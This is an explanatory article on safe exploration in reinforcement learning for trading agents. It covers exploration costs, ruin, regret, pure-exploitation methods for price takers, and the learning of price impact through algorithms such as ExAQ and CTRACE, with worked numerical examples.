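# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for trading

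## Why exploration is costly for a trading agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. In trading, the decisions are what to buy or sell, how much, when and at what price. The agent has to experiment because it has no record of what an action does until it tries it, such as placing a large order at midday. A video game can be restarted after a bad trial, but a bad trial in a market loses money and can use up all the agent's capital. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can keep learning from trials while keeping its losses within a limit set in advance.

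### A day's selling as a learning problem

Suppose an agent must sell 10,000 shares, at about $50 each, between the open and the close of one trading day, and may place one order in each of ten equal time slots. The *state* is the information the agent has when it chooses an order, which includes the slots left, the shares left, current prices and their recent movements. The *action* is the number of shares it sells in that slot. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here the cash from the sale minus the value of the same shares at the opening price. An *episode* is one run from open to close, and a penalty for shares left unsold at the end encourages the agent to sell them all. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state, such as selling 1,000 shares in every slot.

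The agent judges a policy by its expected total reward. Some tasks, such as running a pension fund, have no natural end, so the total could grow without bound. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a dollar 100 steps away counts for about 37 cents. The one-day seller can do without a discount because its task ends. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2021), a survey of the field, also drops the discount when the horizon is finite and adds a final reward at the deadline.

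The survey calls the seller's task optimal execution. In portfolio choice, the agent divides its wealth among several assets and usually earns a reward based on return, or on return per unit of risk. A market maker posts a price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell. It earns the difference and tries not to build up a large holding. In hedging, the agent has typically sold an option (a contract whose value depends on a stock) and trades the stock to offset changes in that value. A bad trial does different harm in each task. The seller gets a poor price for shares it had to sell anyway, while the market maker can end up holding stock it didn't want. A portfolio manager pays to enter a trial allocation and again to leave it, and a hedger that tries not trading is exposed to changes in the option's value in the meantime.

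### How agents explore

*Exploration* means taking an action partly to learn its effect, not just because it looks best now. *Pure exploitation* means always taking the action that currently looks best. Hambly and colleagues note that pure exploitation is easy to implement but tends to get stuck on an inferior solution. For example, if the last slot of the day can absorb orders twice the usual size, a seller that never tries one will not find out.

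The simplest remedy, ε-greedy exploration, is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise. If the seller acts at random 5% of the time, about 40% of its days will contain at least one random order. Suppose each share in an order lowers the price received for the whole order by a hundredth of a cent, a linear price impact as in the classical Almgren–Chriss model of execution. Selling 1,000 shares then costs 10 cents a share, or $100, and ten such orders cost $1,000 over the day. If the first order is instead random, anywhere from nothing to all 10,000 shares, the expected cost of the day rises to about $3,700, even if the agent sells the remainder evenly.

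Huang (2018), in *Financial Trading as a Game*, calls random exploration infeasible in trading because of the transaction costs it would incur. His figures allow a rough estimate of those costs. His simulated agent traded currencies every 15 minutes, holding one unit long, one unit short or nothing. It paid the spread on every unit of change in its position, which was $0.80 a unit on the euro–dollar pair. An agent holding a position that instead chose at random in one step out of ten would pay about two spreads per random choice, one to move away and one to return. Over a year of 252 trading days, this adds up to roughly $3,900. Huang reports a profit of about $9,500 a year on that pair, on an account of 100,000, for an agent that took no random actions. Random trials would therefore have taken some 40% of the profit at the $0.80 spread, and more than all of it at the widest spread he tested.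 "Infeasible" seems fair at the widest spread, but a little strong at $0.80.

A *randomized policy* explores more sensibly by drawing every action from a probability distribution that favours actions with higher estimated value, so the agent often orders 1,200 shares and hardly ever 9,000. Many algorithms keep the distribution wide by adding a term to the reward for its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. *Reinforcement Learning for Speculative Trading under Exploratory Framework* (2026) applies this to the timing of entry into and exit from a trade. A policy that always picks one fixed action is never optimal under the paper's objective, because its entropy is minus infinity. The agent therefore keeps randomizing as long as the entropy term has any weight, even after it has learned what it needed to know.

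The third common method gives a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried. The agent adds to each action's estimated value a bonus that shrinks with the number of tries, then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the seller has tried orders of 1,000 shares 400 times, at an estimated cost of $100 each, and an order of 4,000 shares once, at a cost of $1,600. If the bonus is $2,000 divided by the square root of the number of tries, the small order scores −100 + 100 = 0 and the large one scores −1,600 + 2,000 = 400, so the agent places the large order. If that order also costs $1,600, the large order's bonus falls to about $1,414 and its score to −186, and the agent goes back to small orders. This method learns efficiently, but it sends the agent first to the actions it has tried least, and in a market other traders may have good reasons for avoiding those actions.

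None of these methods, in its basic form, sets a limit on losses. A loss affects them only by lowering an estimate of average reward.

### What a trial can cost

The smallest costs are fees, taxes and the *spread*, which is the gap between the highest price at which others will buy and the lowest at which they will sell. A seller can earn part of the spread by waiting for a buyer to accept its price, but gives it up by selling at once. Delay also has a cost. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) counts market movement between the decision to trade and the trade itself among the hidden costs of trading.

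The cost of *price impact*, the change in price caused by the trader's own orders, grows faster than the order. Under the linear rule above, an order four times as large costs sixteen times as much. Part of the impact can also persist. If a trial order of 4,000 shares leaves the price 5 cents lower for the rest of the day, the trader loses a further $300 on the 6,000 shares still to sell.

Trading too little carries the opposite danger of holding an unwanted position through a price move. In *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*, Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) of J.P. Morgan's electronic trading group explain that instant execution moves the market against the client, while very slow execution exposes the client to market moves in the meantime. If the seller experiments with waiting, and the stock falls 3% while it holds 5,000 shares more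 than planned, the experiment costs $7,500. They also note that nobody knows for certain whether a trade was good until well afterward, and that an agent which reconsiders its orders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If 5% of those actions were random, the agent would run 180 trials an hour, and most would still be unjudged when the next one started.

Borrowing makes exploration more costly. Suppose a trading account holds $100,000, borrows $400,000, and buys $500,000 of stock. The broker requires the account's own share to stay above 10% of the position's value. If the stock falls about 11%, the broker issues a *margin call*, and the trader must add cash at once or the broker will sell the position at whatever price it fetches. A 20% fall wipes out the account's own money. This is *ruin*, and unlike other losses, it leaves the agent no further trials from which to learn or recover.

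Rules also prohibit an agent from trying some actions at all. Regulators in some regions, for example, require that trading algorithms not disrupt orderly markets. Bacoyannis and colleagues distinguish actions that are bad because of their outcomes from actions that are bad because a rule forbids them. An agent can learn to avoid the first kind, but it cannot learn the second from its own history, so people have to write those rules in.

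### Why a good average does not protect the trader

Suppose a trial gains 3% of the account with probability 99% and loses the whole account with probability 1%. Its expected return is almost 2%, so an agent that maximizes expected wealth will take it every time. After 250 such trials, the expected value of the account is about 131 times its starting value, but the chance of surviving all 250 is about 8%. No account ends near that average, because the few survivors hold about 1,600 times their starting money and the rest have nothing.

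Averaging over many traders, or over many restarts of a simulation, lets some traders' gains offset others' losses. A single trader with one account goes through the trials in sequence and cannot recover after losing everything. Ruin theory, which studies the probability of ever reaching that point, matters when an agent explores on a fixed loss budget.

Standard learning theory mostly assumes away the cost of exploration. Q-learning is a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Hambly and colleagues state Watkins and Dayan's classical theorem that these estimates eventually converge to the true values, but the theorem's conditions can hold only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent with a finite account cannot do this with real money when some of its actions can empty the account. The episodic set-up also obscures the problem,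 because each episode usually starts afresh, whereas a trading account starts each day with whatever was left the day before.

### Regret and uncertainty

The usual measure of what learning costs is *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. If V* is the expected reward of the best policy in one episode, and V₁, …, V_K are those of the policies the agent actually used in K episodes, then

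R(K) = K·V* − (V₁ + … + V_K).

Suppose the best policy for selling costs $1,000 a day, and the agent averages $1,300 a day for its first 100 days and then matches the best policy. Its regret is $30,000. The regret would be the same if the agent had an expected excess cost of $30,000 on one day and matched the best policy on all the others. A firm may be able to absorb $300 a day but not $30,000 at once, so a guarantee of low regret is a poor guide to whether the firm will survive long enough to benefit.

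Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on which kind of uncertainty it can reduce. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more data reduces it. An example is the seller not knowing how far an order of 1,000 shares moves the price. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in outcomes that remains however much data the agent gathers, such as the effect of news that arrives in the next half hour. Exploration can pay off only by reducing epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty affects how many trials that takes. If an order of 1,000 shares lowers the price by 10 cents, and ordinary price movements add an error of about 30 cents to each measurement, the agent needs some 225 orders to estimate the effect to within 2 cents either way (one standard error). With orders of 4,000 shares, whose effect is four times as large, about 14 give the same relative precision. The trials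 that provide information fastest are therefore also the most expensive. *Adaptive Execution* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for a trader who learns its unknown price impact by placing larger orders than current information would justify.

Markets change, so what an agent learns by exploring can go out of date. Hambly and colleagues warn that older data may be of little help in the current market. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore grow again after the agent has paid to reduce it.

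### Safe at the end or safe throughout

*Safety during learning* requires every policy the agent uses during training to stay within the loss limit, whether that limit applies to average losses, extreme losses or the fall from the account's highest value. This is stricter than requiring only the final policy to be safe, because an agent can break every limit during training and still end up with a safe policy.

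An agent that has already found a good plan can still get bad results while it explores. For example, a policy might hold back 5,000 shares for the last slot, when buyers are plentiful. If the agent follows this policy exactly, it sells every share. But if it still acts at random 5% of the time, the last order will be random on about one day in twenty, and thousands of shares may remain unsold overnight. Q-learning values the plan as though those random actions would not happen. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, estimates the value of the policy actually in use, including its exploratory steps, so it gives the plan a lower value. This helps, but it doesn't limit how many shares the agent can leave unsold.

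The importance of the stricter demand depends on where the agent learns. Training on a fixed record of past prices and orders puts no money at risk, but the record cannot react to the agent. Hambly and colleagues, for example, describe a market-making agent trained on reconstructed past order books, where its own orders could not affect the market. A simulator responds to the agent's orders and can be restarted at will, so ruin wastes only computing time. Hambly and colleagues also note that with a simulator, even the crudest exploration, trying every action in every state uniformly at random, is enough for the most efficient learning algorithms.

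An agent that explores in a simulator learns whatever the simulator's builder assumed. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) reports that most open-source trading environments assume negligible or fixed transaction costs. In its experiments, replacing such a cost model with one based on Almgren and Chriss cut one stock-trading agent's daily trading costs from $200,000 to $8,000 and its daily turnover from 19% to 1%. An agent trained with the original cost model would go on trading heavily in a live account.

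An agent can learn how the market responds to its own orders only by trading real money, which is also the only setting where breaching the limit costs money. Hambly and colleagues consider continuous updating during trading impractical for many financial tasks. They find it more plausible to fix an exploration scheme in advance, collect data with it during trading hours and update the algorithm after the close. This also lets a risk manager inspect the scheme before the market opens. Hambly and colleagues add that investors tend to restrict exploration, and they compare this with methods that keep an agent's earnings above a fixed baseline at all times while it experiments. How much a trader needs to restrict exploration depends first on whether its orders move prices. For a price taker, whose orders are too small to do so, *Data-Driven Merton's Strategies via Policy Randomization* (2023)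 argues that exploration no longer means giving up payoff to gain information.

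## When a trader can learn without experimenting

A small trader's position has no effect on where the price goes next, so the trader can work out what other positions would have earned without trying them. If a stock rises by $1 while the trader holds 100 shares, the trader makes $100. Holding 300 shares would have made $300, and a *short* position of 100 shares, in which the trader sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls, would have lost $100.

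Huang built his 2018 currency-trading agent around this fact, with a technique he called *action augmentation*. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent revises its value estimate only for the action it took. Huang's agent revised its estimates for all three of its actions (long, short or no position) after every step, because the profit on a long position determines the profit on a short one. Suppose the agent holds nothing, the spread is $0.80 a unit, and the price then rises by $5. Going long would have earned $4.20, going short would have lost $5.80, and staying out would have earned nothing. The agent can calculate all three results whichever action it chose. It always took the action with the highest estimated value, because random actions would have cost it spreads without providing new information.

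### What one price path reveals

The same reasoning covers a whole portfolio. Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, start from the equation for an investor's wealth. Let x be the investor's wealth and uᵢ the amount held in stock i, both discounted at the riskless interest rate. Let Sᵢ be the price of stock i and S₀ the value of a riskless account. Over a short interval, wealth changes by

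dx = Σ uᵢ · (dSᵢ/Sᵢ) − (Σ uᵢ) · (dS₀/S₀).

The first term is the gain on the stocks, and the second is the interest the investor gave up or paid to hold them. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever process drives the prices. The investor chooses the amounts uᵢ and can observe the returns on all the stocks, including those it doesn't own. It can therefore use one recorded price path to calculate what every possible portfolio would have earned over that period.

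Huang and colleagues conclude that a price taker has no reason to explore for information. They contrast this with the bandit problem, the standard model of exploration, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

The argument still holds with fees and spreads, as long as the trader knows the formula for them. The trader doesn't know how prices will move next, but evidence about that arrives at the same rate whatever the trader holds, so experimenting with trades doesn't speed up learning. Learning can be very slow. If a stock's annual return has a standard deviation of 20%, an estimate of its average annual return from 20 years of prices still has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

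### Separating the market from the account

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their *partially controllable Markov decision process* splits the state in two. The exogenous part, such as prices and trading volumes, evolves independently of the agent's actions. The controllable part is what the agent's actions change, such as its shares and cash. The probability of the next state is then a product of two factors:

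P(next state | state, action) = P(next holdings | holdings, market, action) × P(next market | market).

The agent knows the factor for holdings in advance, because buying ten shares adds ten to its holding and reduces its cash by ten times the share price. It also knows the formula for its reward. It has to learn only the factor for the market, which does not depend on its action.

The algorithm ExAVI (Exogenous-Aware Value Iteration) learns the market factor by counting. Suppose the price stood at $50.00 in the third slot on 40 past days and moved to $50.02 on 10 of them. ExAVI estimates the probability of that move as one quarter, whatever the agent did on those days. After each episode, it updates its counts, combines them with the known rules for holdings, and works backward from the deadline to find the policy that would be best if the estimates were correct. The agent follows that policy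 exactly in the next episode.

UCBVI (Upper Confidence Bound Value Iteration), a standard algorithm for general decision processes, also works backward from the deadline, but it needs a separate count for every combination of market, holding and action. If the agent avoids a combination because its estimated value is mistakenly low, the count stops growing and the error could go uncorrected. To prevent this, UCBVI adds a bonus to actions that have been tried only a few times. ExAVI needs no bonus because the agent's choices don't affect which states the market visits, so its counts grow at the same pace under every policy.

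Let M be the number of market states, C the number of possible holdings, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is with high probability at most

- H²√(MCAK) + H³M²C²A for UCBVI,
- H²√(MK) + H³M² for ExAVI.

C and A appear in ExAVI's bound only inside logarithms. Maran and colleagues also set up an execution task with 101 inventory levels and 101 actions. For a task of that size, the leading term, which grows with √K, shrinks by a factor of √(101 × 101) = 101. The bound on average regret per episode therefore reaches any given level in about one ten-thousandth as many episodes.

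These figures compare worst-case guarantees, which are weak in absolute terms. The execution task has 200 steps and 1,000 possible prices. With rewards scaled as above, regret cannot exceed 200 per episode, yet the leading term of ExAVI's bound stays above that ceiling for about the first 40 million episodes. The bounds are more useful for showing how the guarantees change with problem size. A finer grid of holdings or order sizes makes UCBVI's guarantee much worse but barely changes ExAVI's.

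An agent that never experiments still has regret, because it trades on estimates that are wrong at first. Maran and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is some partially controllable process on which its expected regret is at least of the order of √(MK). ExAVI's leading term matches this in M and K, though not in H. The proof amounts to a betting game in which the market enters one of many conditions at random and the agent bets on whether it will then go up or down. The agent sees the outcome whichever way it bets, so it has nothing to explore. Suppose one condition has come up 100 times, and the true chance of a rise is either 52.5% or 47.5%. The observed frequency has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the agent still can't tell reliably which way to bet. Each bet it has already made in the less likely direction has added to its regret.

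### Counterfactual updates in an execution task

Maran and colleagues also adapt Q-learning, which estimates values directly instead of first estimating probabilities. Their version, ExAQ, makes *counterfactual updates*, which revise the values of actions the agent did not take, in positions it did not hold. After each observed market move, ExAQ uses the known rules to calculate where every action would have led from every possible holding, then revises all of those values at the price the agent saw. In the execution task, ExAQ updates 10,201 estimates after each price move, whereas ordinary Q-learning would update one. Computation per step grows by the same factor. The regret bound falls from √(H⁵MCAK) to √(H⁵MK), again a factor of 101 for this task.

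In the experiment, the agent had to sell 100 shares over 200 steps while a simulated price moved on a grid between 90 and 110. Its reward was the sale revenue, minus an execution cost that included a term proportional to the square of the order size, minus a penalty for holding shares in a volatile market. ExAQ converged within roughly 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly over 20,000. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method based on neural networks, reached a return comparable to ExAQ's, but its learning was unstable. Q-learning and PPO sold nearly all the shares in the first 25 steps, while ExAQ spread its sales over about 90 steps.

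This task was too large for planning methods that store a full table of probabilities, so Maran and colleagues compared ExAVI with UCBVI on smaller problems instead. In a simulated taxi grid with random traffic jams, ExAVI found the best routes within a few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands.

The execution task suits ExAQ unusually well. The simulated price has no drift, so waiting for a better price gains nothing on average, and the best schedule depends almost entirely on the execution cost and the holding penalty. ExAQ had the formulas for both from the start, while Q-learning and PPO had to learn them by trial. ExAQ does learn faster, but much of the speed-up comes from this extra information.

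The task also assumes that the agent's orders have no effect on the market price. A large order costs more per share, but the next price is the same as if the agent had not traded. Maran and colleagues argue that this is less restrictive than it looks, because the Almgren–Chriss model can account for both temporary and permanent price impact in the reward, without changing the price process. This works for a trader who already knows the size of the impact.

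### Too many holdings for a table

ExAVI and ExAQ store a value for every possible holding, which is impractical for an account that can hold any dollar amount. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extend the no-exploration result to continuous holdings. They also assume that the agent knows its reward formula and how its holdings change, and that the market evolves independently of its trades.

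In the simplest case, the trader makes one-step bets and learns after each round what all A available positions would have earned. The trader can then follow a rule called follow-the-leader, which takes the position with the best average so far. Its expected total regret over K rounds is at most 2σ√((K − 1) ln A), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Going from 3 positions to 300 multiplies this bound by only about 2.3.

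For problems with many steps, the algorithm LSVI-PE (Least-Squares Value Iteration with Pure Exploitation) calculates values at a few chosen holdings, called anchors, and estimates the rest from them. The simplest version interpolates between anchors. With anchors at 50 and 75 shares, for example, the value of holding 60 shares is 0.6 times the value at 50 plus 0.4 times the value at 75. With N such anchors, regret is at most of the order of MH√(NK), regardless of how many possible holdings and actions there are. If interpolation cannot represent the true values, however, the bound gains a term proportional to K, so a crude set of anchors can keep costing money indefinitely. The method also requires a finite number of market states, so someone has to decide which market conditions to treat as the same.

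The usual proof relies on the bonus to ensure that the agent never underestimates the value of the best policy. Without a bonus, the agent may underestimate it, and the agent never sees that policy in action. Liang and colleagues therefore construct the path that the best policy would have followed through the same sequence of market states. Because the agent's actions don't affect the market, the observed sequence is as informative about the best policy as it is about the agent's own.

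The simulations agree with the theory. In one, an agent buys, stores and sells a good at prices it cannot influence, with a transaction cost on every trade. LSVI-PE outperformed a version with an exploration bonus at all three horizons tested. The bonus steers the agent toward positions that look worse, and in this setting the agent gains no extra information by taking them.

### Training with random positions, trading without them

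Despite their conclusion about price takers, Huang and colleagues train their own portfolio algorithm with a randomized policy, for a technical reason. Their investor wants the lowest variance of final wealth for a chosen expected final wealth. The algorithm draws the amounts to hold from a normal distribution with mean −φ₁(x − w). It learns both φ₁, which sets the size and mix of the stock holdings, and w, a reference level of wealth.

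To improve φ₁, the algorithm uses a *policy gradient*, an estimate of how performance would change if the policy's parameters changed slightly. The estimate is the derivative of the log-probability of the position drawn, multiplied by the difference between the actual and predicted results. The derivative shows how to make that position more likely. The update therefore makes positions that did better than predicted more likely and those that did worse less likely. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one position, so the derivative does not exist for such a policy.

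Huang and colleagues sample the random positions without trading them, and use the wealth equation to calculate what each would have earned at the observed prices. The real account holds the mean of the distribution. The amount of randomness still affects learning, because the gradient estimate is noisy when the distribution is very narrow or very wide.

Huang and colleagues prove that trading the random positions would only add risk. If two policies have the same mean and one is more random, both give the same expected final wealth, but the more random policy gives a variance at least as high. For example, suppose a stock's monthly return averages 1% with a standard deviation of 5%. A fixed holding of $10,000 earns $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $500. If the holding is instead random, with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000, the average gain is still $100,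 but its standard deviation rises to about $561. *Continuous-Time Optimal Investment with Portfolio Constraints* (Chau, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) finds a related effect for investors who maximize expected utility, whose final wealth is more widely spread and has a heavier tail under randomization. A trader with a loss limit therefore has good reason to draw the random positions without trading them.

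The algorithm's guarantee concerns the Sharpe ratio, which is average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of return. If SR* is the best achievable Sharpe ratio and SRₙ is the ratio of the deterministic policy after n rounds of learning, then

E[Σ (SR* − SRₙ)] ≤ C + C√(N (log N)^p log log N),

where the sum runs over N episodes and C and p are constants that do not depend on N. The average shortfall therefore goes to zero, roughly as one over the square root of N, and halving it takes about four times as many episodes. If each episode is a month of new market data, a trader with 20 years of experience would need another 60.

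The proof assumes a Black–Scholes market, in which trading is free and the interest rate and each stock's expected return and volatility are constant. It also ignores the error from trading at intervals instead of continuously. Expected returns in a real market are unlikely to stay constant for 80 years, so the theorem is better read as evidence that the method is sound in principle than as a forecast for an actual account.

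Huang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on historical prices. They took S&P 500 stocks that had traded continuously from 1990 to 2020 and kept the first 300 in alphabetical order. They drew ten of these at random, trained on the data up to 2000, and traded monthly from 2000 to 2020 with a target return of 15% a year, updating the policy as new data arrived. They repeated this 100 times and compared the results with 13 alternatives, including the index, an equally weighted portfolio and two general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithms. They report that their strategy was consistently among the best, especially in volatile falling markets, and clearly beat the continuous-time strategy that estimates the market's parameters and then calculates a portfolio from them.

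Historical prices are a fair test for a price taker, whose trades would not have changed them. The choice of stocks is less fair because it excludes every company that failed or was taken over during those 30 years. This makes any strategy that buys from the remaining stocks look better against the index, which was not filtered this way. The comparison with the parameter-estimating strategy is more convincing because both strategies used the same stocks.

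Trading without random actions does not make this strategy safe. Its holding, −φ₁(x − w), grows as wealth x falls further below w. With a single stock, φ₁ = 2 and w = $120,000, an account worth $100,000 holds $40,000 of stock. If the account falls to $80,000, it holds $80,000 of stock, and at $60,000 it holds $120,000, half of it bought with borrowed money. Huang and colleagues count bankruptcies in their tests and keep an account at zero once its wealth reaches zero. The algorithm minimizes variance around a target, but its objective does not limit how much the account can lose along the way.

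### Where pure exploitation fails

All of these results depend on the agent knowing its reward formula and how its actions change its holdings. Without that knowledge, an agent that never experiments can repeat a mistake forever. Suppose a trader sends each order to one of two exchanges. Orders fill 60% of the time at exchange A and 50% at exchange B. The trader knows what a filled order earns but not these rates.

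Suppose a trader tries each exchange once, then always picks the one with the better record. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, the order at A fails and the order at B fills. A's fill rate then stays at zero and B's stays above zero, so the trader never returns to A and loses an average of one fill per ten orders. Averaged over all cases, its regret is at least 0.02 fills per order, or about 200 fills over 10,000 orders and 2,000 over 100,000. A few more trials of A would probably have corrected the mistake.

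Liang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For every pure-exploitation algorithm, there is some decision process with unknown rewards, or with unknown rules for the controllable state, on which regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They call known rewards and rules necessary for pure exploitation to work, but they prove only that it fails on some problems without that knowledge. They also cite work in which greedy agents do well without it because the situations they face are varied enough to make deliberate exploration unnecessary.

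A trader can't count on that kind of luck with its own orders. It doesn't know in advance how often others will accept a price it posts, or how far a large trade will move the price. It can't learn either from price records alone.

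## What can be learned only by placing orders

Price impact is the best-known thing that an agent can learn only by trading. Hendricks and Wilcox (2014), in *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution*, separate it into two parts. Temporary impact arises when an order uses up the offers available at the current price, and it fades by the next trading period. Permanent impact lasts at least until the trader has finished, because other traders notice the volume and adjust their prices.

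The agent has to trade to learn about three other things. The first is how likely a *limit order*, an offer to trade at a set price or better, is to fill. That depends on the order's place in the queue and on how other traders react to it. The second is how many shares are available in *dark pools*, venues that match orders without displaying them. The third is why others trade with it. If prices tend to fall soon after the agent buys, the sellers probably knew something it didn't, but it has to buy to collect that evidence.

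### What it costs to measure price impact

Suppose an order of u shares moves the price by λu plus noise with standard deviation σ, and costs the trader λu². Dividing the price move by u gives an estimate of λ with a standard error of σ/u. Averaging over n orders reduces this to s = σ/(u√n), so reaching a chosen s takes n = σ²/(s²u²) orders. The total cost is

n · λu² = λσ²/s².

Smaller orders reduce the loss on each trial but not the total cost of measuring λ, the price impact per share, to a given precision, because the order size cancels out. Suppose λ is $0.000001, so that an order of 1,000 shares moves the price by a tenth of a cent, and σ, the standard deviation of the noise in the price change for each order, is 5 cents. To measure λ with a standard error of 10%, the trader can place 250,000 orders of 1,000 shares, at a cost of $1 per order, or 2,500 orders of 10,000 shares, at a cost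 of $100 per order. The total is $250,000 either way.

Price impact costs more to measure in more liquid markets. Halving the impact coefficient λ doubles the cost of estimating it to a given percentage error, because a smaller effect is harder to detect through the same noise.

The example leaves out several factors that make order size matter. If the trader also pays half a cent a share in spread, the small orders cost a further $1.25 million and the large ones only $125,000, because the small orders add up to ten times as many shares. If impact instead grows with the square root of order size, the small orders cost about a third as much in impact as the large ones. At one order every five minutes, the 2,500 large orders take about 32 trading days, while the 250,000 small ones take almost 13 years, by which time λ will have changed. The impact of one order may also linger and distort the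 next measurement.

Traders usually place orders for reasons other than learning. A trader that already buys and sells 10,000 shares at a time to make a profit gets the same measurements from those trades as it would from exploratory orders, at no extra cost.

### Why an overestimate of impact lasts

In *Adaptive Execution*, Beomsoo Park and Benjamin Van Roy study a trader who learns its impact while trading for profit. In their model, the price change in period t is

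Δpₜ = g·fₜ₋₁ + λuₜ + Σ γₘ(dₘ,ₜ − dₘ,ₜ₋₁) + εₜ, where dₘ,ₜ = rₘdₘ,ₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Here f is a set of signals that help predict returns, such as recent price changes, and g gives their weights. The trader buys u shares (negative for a sale), λ is permanent impact, and ε is noise. Each d is a running total of the trader's past orders that shrinks by a factor r every period, so the γ terms represent impact that fades. In the simulated market, an order of 100,000 shares moves the price by 2.3 cents at once. Of this, 0.2 cents is permanent and the rest fades with half-lives of 7.5 to 45 minutes. Noise over five minutes has a standard deviation of 3.6 cents.

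The trader knows g, which it can estimate from price records without trading, and the decay rates r. It has to learn λ and the γ's from its own orders. It aims to maximize the average gain in the value of its position, minus a penalty proportional to the square of the position.

A trader can re-estimate the coefficients by least squares after every period and trade as if the estimates were correct. Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*, and it is a form of pure exploitation. A trader that overestimates its impact will then place smaller orders, which provide less evidence that the estimate is wrong.

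In the earlier example, suppose a signal predicts a gain of 2 cents a share, so the trader's expected profit is 0.02u − λu². With the correct λ, the trader orders 10,000 shares and makes $100. If it believes λ is five times too high, it orders 2,000 shares and makes $36. The price then moves by only 0.2 cents against 5 cents of noise, so the trader needs about 156 orders before the data differ from its estimate by two standard errors. If it believes λ is five times too low, it orders 50,000 shares and loses $1,500, but it needs only about six orders to detect the mistake.

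Both mistakes cost about $10,000 in total compared with the best policy, so their regret is about the same. But the underestimate is worse for a trader with a loss limit, because it takes about $9,000 out of the account in six orders, while the overestimate results in missed profits.

### How CTRACE updates its estimates

Park and Van Roy address the problem with the *confidence-triggered regularized adaptive certainty equivalent* policy, or CTRACE. In each period, it does the following:

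1. It places the order that would be best if its current estimates were correct.
2. It adds the new order to a matrix V, which records how much the trader's orders have varied.
3. It re-estimates the coefficients only if the smallest eigenvalue of V has reached κ + Ct and at least τ periods have passed since the last update. Otherwise it keeps the old estimates.

The smallest eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about the least precisely estimated combination of coefficients. Requiring it to grow in proportion to time t stops the trader from acting on erratic estimates based on too little variation.

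When CTRACE does update, it minimizes the squared prediction errors plus κ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The second term, the *regularization*, pulls the estimates toward zero. This makes them less variable, so large overestimates become rarer, and it makes the remaining errors more likely to be underestimates, which lead to larger orders and faster learning. CTRACE therefore explores without placing any random orders. But underestimating is also the more dangerous mistake in the example, and only the penalty on large positions limits the resulting losses.

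Park and Van Roy prove that the expected regret of CTRACE over T periods is of the order of log² T. Changing signals keep the trader buying and selling, so information about impact accumulates in proportion to time. As a result, the squared estimation error after t periods is of the order of (log t)/t. The profit lost in each period is proportional to that squared error, and summing these losses over T periods gives log² T. An earlier algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, for a broader class of problems, has a bound of the order of √T. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 periods multiplies √T by 10, but log² T by only about 2.5.

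The constants make the bound much less useful than this suggests. The bound's logarithmic growth begins only after a start-up period. With the six decay rates and two signals in Park and Van Roy's simulation, the formula for this period gives at least 190 million five-minute steps, or more than 9,000 years of trading.

CTRACE did far better than that in simulation. Park and Van Roy simulated 600 paths of 3,000 five-minute periods, or about 38 trading days, for a $50 stock with 10% annual volatility. CTRACE had significantly lower regret than certainty equivalence, and both the regularization and the restriction on updates contributed. After about 32 days, the mean squared difference between its orders and the best orders was at most 3% of the mean square of the best orders. The Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári algorithm did worse than certainty equivalence. It explores more by deliberately assuming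 the lowest impact consistent with the data, and the extra exploration cost too much when ordinary trading already provided most of the information.

In these simulations, Park and Van Roy chose κ and the update threshold by comparing simulated profits, which a trader facing an unknown market cannot do as reliably. They also set the minimum gap between updates, τ, to one period, but the theorem requires a longer gap, so the simulations support the method without testing the version that the theorem covers.

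### When the trader does not know how impact fades

CTRACE has only a few numbers to learn because it knows the decay rates. Neuman and Zhang (2023), in *Statistical Learning with Sublinear Regret of Propagator Models*, drop this assumption. Their trader repeatedly sells a block of shares, one block per episode, at the price

Sₜ = Pₜ − λuₜ − ∫₀ᵗ G(t − s)uₛ ds.

P is what the price would be without the trader's orders, u is the speed of selling, and λ is now the temporary impact. The trader has to learn the whole function G, called the *propagator*, which gives the impact remaining a given time after a sale.

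The algorithm learns λ and G by alternating between two kinds of episode. In an exploration episode, it follows a fixed schedule, such as selling at a constant speed. It estimates λ from the initial drop in price and G from the rest of the price path. In an exploitation episode, it follows the strategy that would be best under its current estimates. That strategy may start with no selling, in which case the opening price gives no information about λ, so the algorithm learns only from exploration episodes. These episodes are fairly mild experiments, since selling at a constant speed is a common way to execute an order.

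Estimating a whole function takes much more data. If G is smooth, the error in its estimate shrinks roughly as N^(−1/6) after N exploration episodes, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes. If G rises steeply as the delay approaches zero, like t^(−1/4), halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. The error in λ shrinks at the usual rate of N^(−1/2).

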